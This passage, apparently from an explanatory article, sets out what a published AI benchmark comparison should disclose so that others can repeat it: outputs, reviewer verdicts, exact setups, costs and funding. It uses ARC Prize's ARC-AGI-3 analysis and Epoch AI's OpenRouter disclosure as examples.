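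The claims don't have to be proved in order. A company can run a trial on its own tasks and choose the better model without using a benchmark. But the result may not apply to another company, whereas a well-checked benchmark gives many readers the same starting point.

### What to publish

Outsiders can check a comparison only if they can repeat each step. A published comparison should include:

- both models' full outputs for every item and every run, next to each other, with the original marks and any errors or missing responses
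- the rule for choosing which items to read, and the list of items that reviewers read
- each reviewer's verdict and reason, including disagreements and undecided items, along with the dated judging rules
- the exact versions of the models, items, answer keys, grader and agent software, and the prompts, reasoning effort, text limits, hosting company and web access
- the cost and running time for each model
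- who paid for the audit, who carried it out and whether they sell a model or a benchmark that the result affects.

ARC Prize already does parts of this routinely. Its testing policy requires each ARC-AGI-3 result to be labeled with the setup that produced it, and its results pages include replays of the games. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces and released their analysis package. The two models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and readers could learn almost nothing from the scores alone about how the models' failures differed.

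Publishing full outputs can reveal a benchmark's secret questions and answers to the next generation of models. The benchmark's makers can instead publish each item's score under a code number, release the outputs for a public subset, and let independent reviewers inspect the rest. ARC Prize has appointed an academic panel to audit its testing process.

The same announcement names five AI laboratories as sponsors of ARC-AGI-3, which makes outside auditing more important. Readers need to know when an interested company has funded a result so they can decide which steps to check, although such funding doesn't make the result wrong. Epoch AI disclosed that OpenRouter, a service that connects users to model hosts, had paid for its experiments on OpenRouter's platform. Epoch AI said it kept full editorial control, and it released the data, so readers who suspect bias can recalculate the results.
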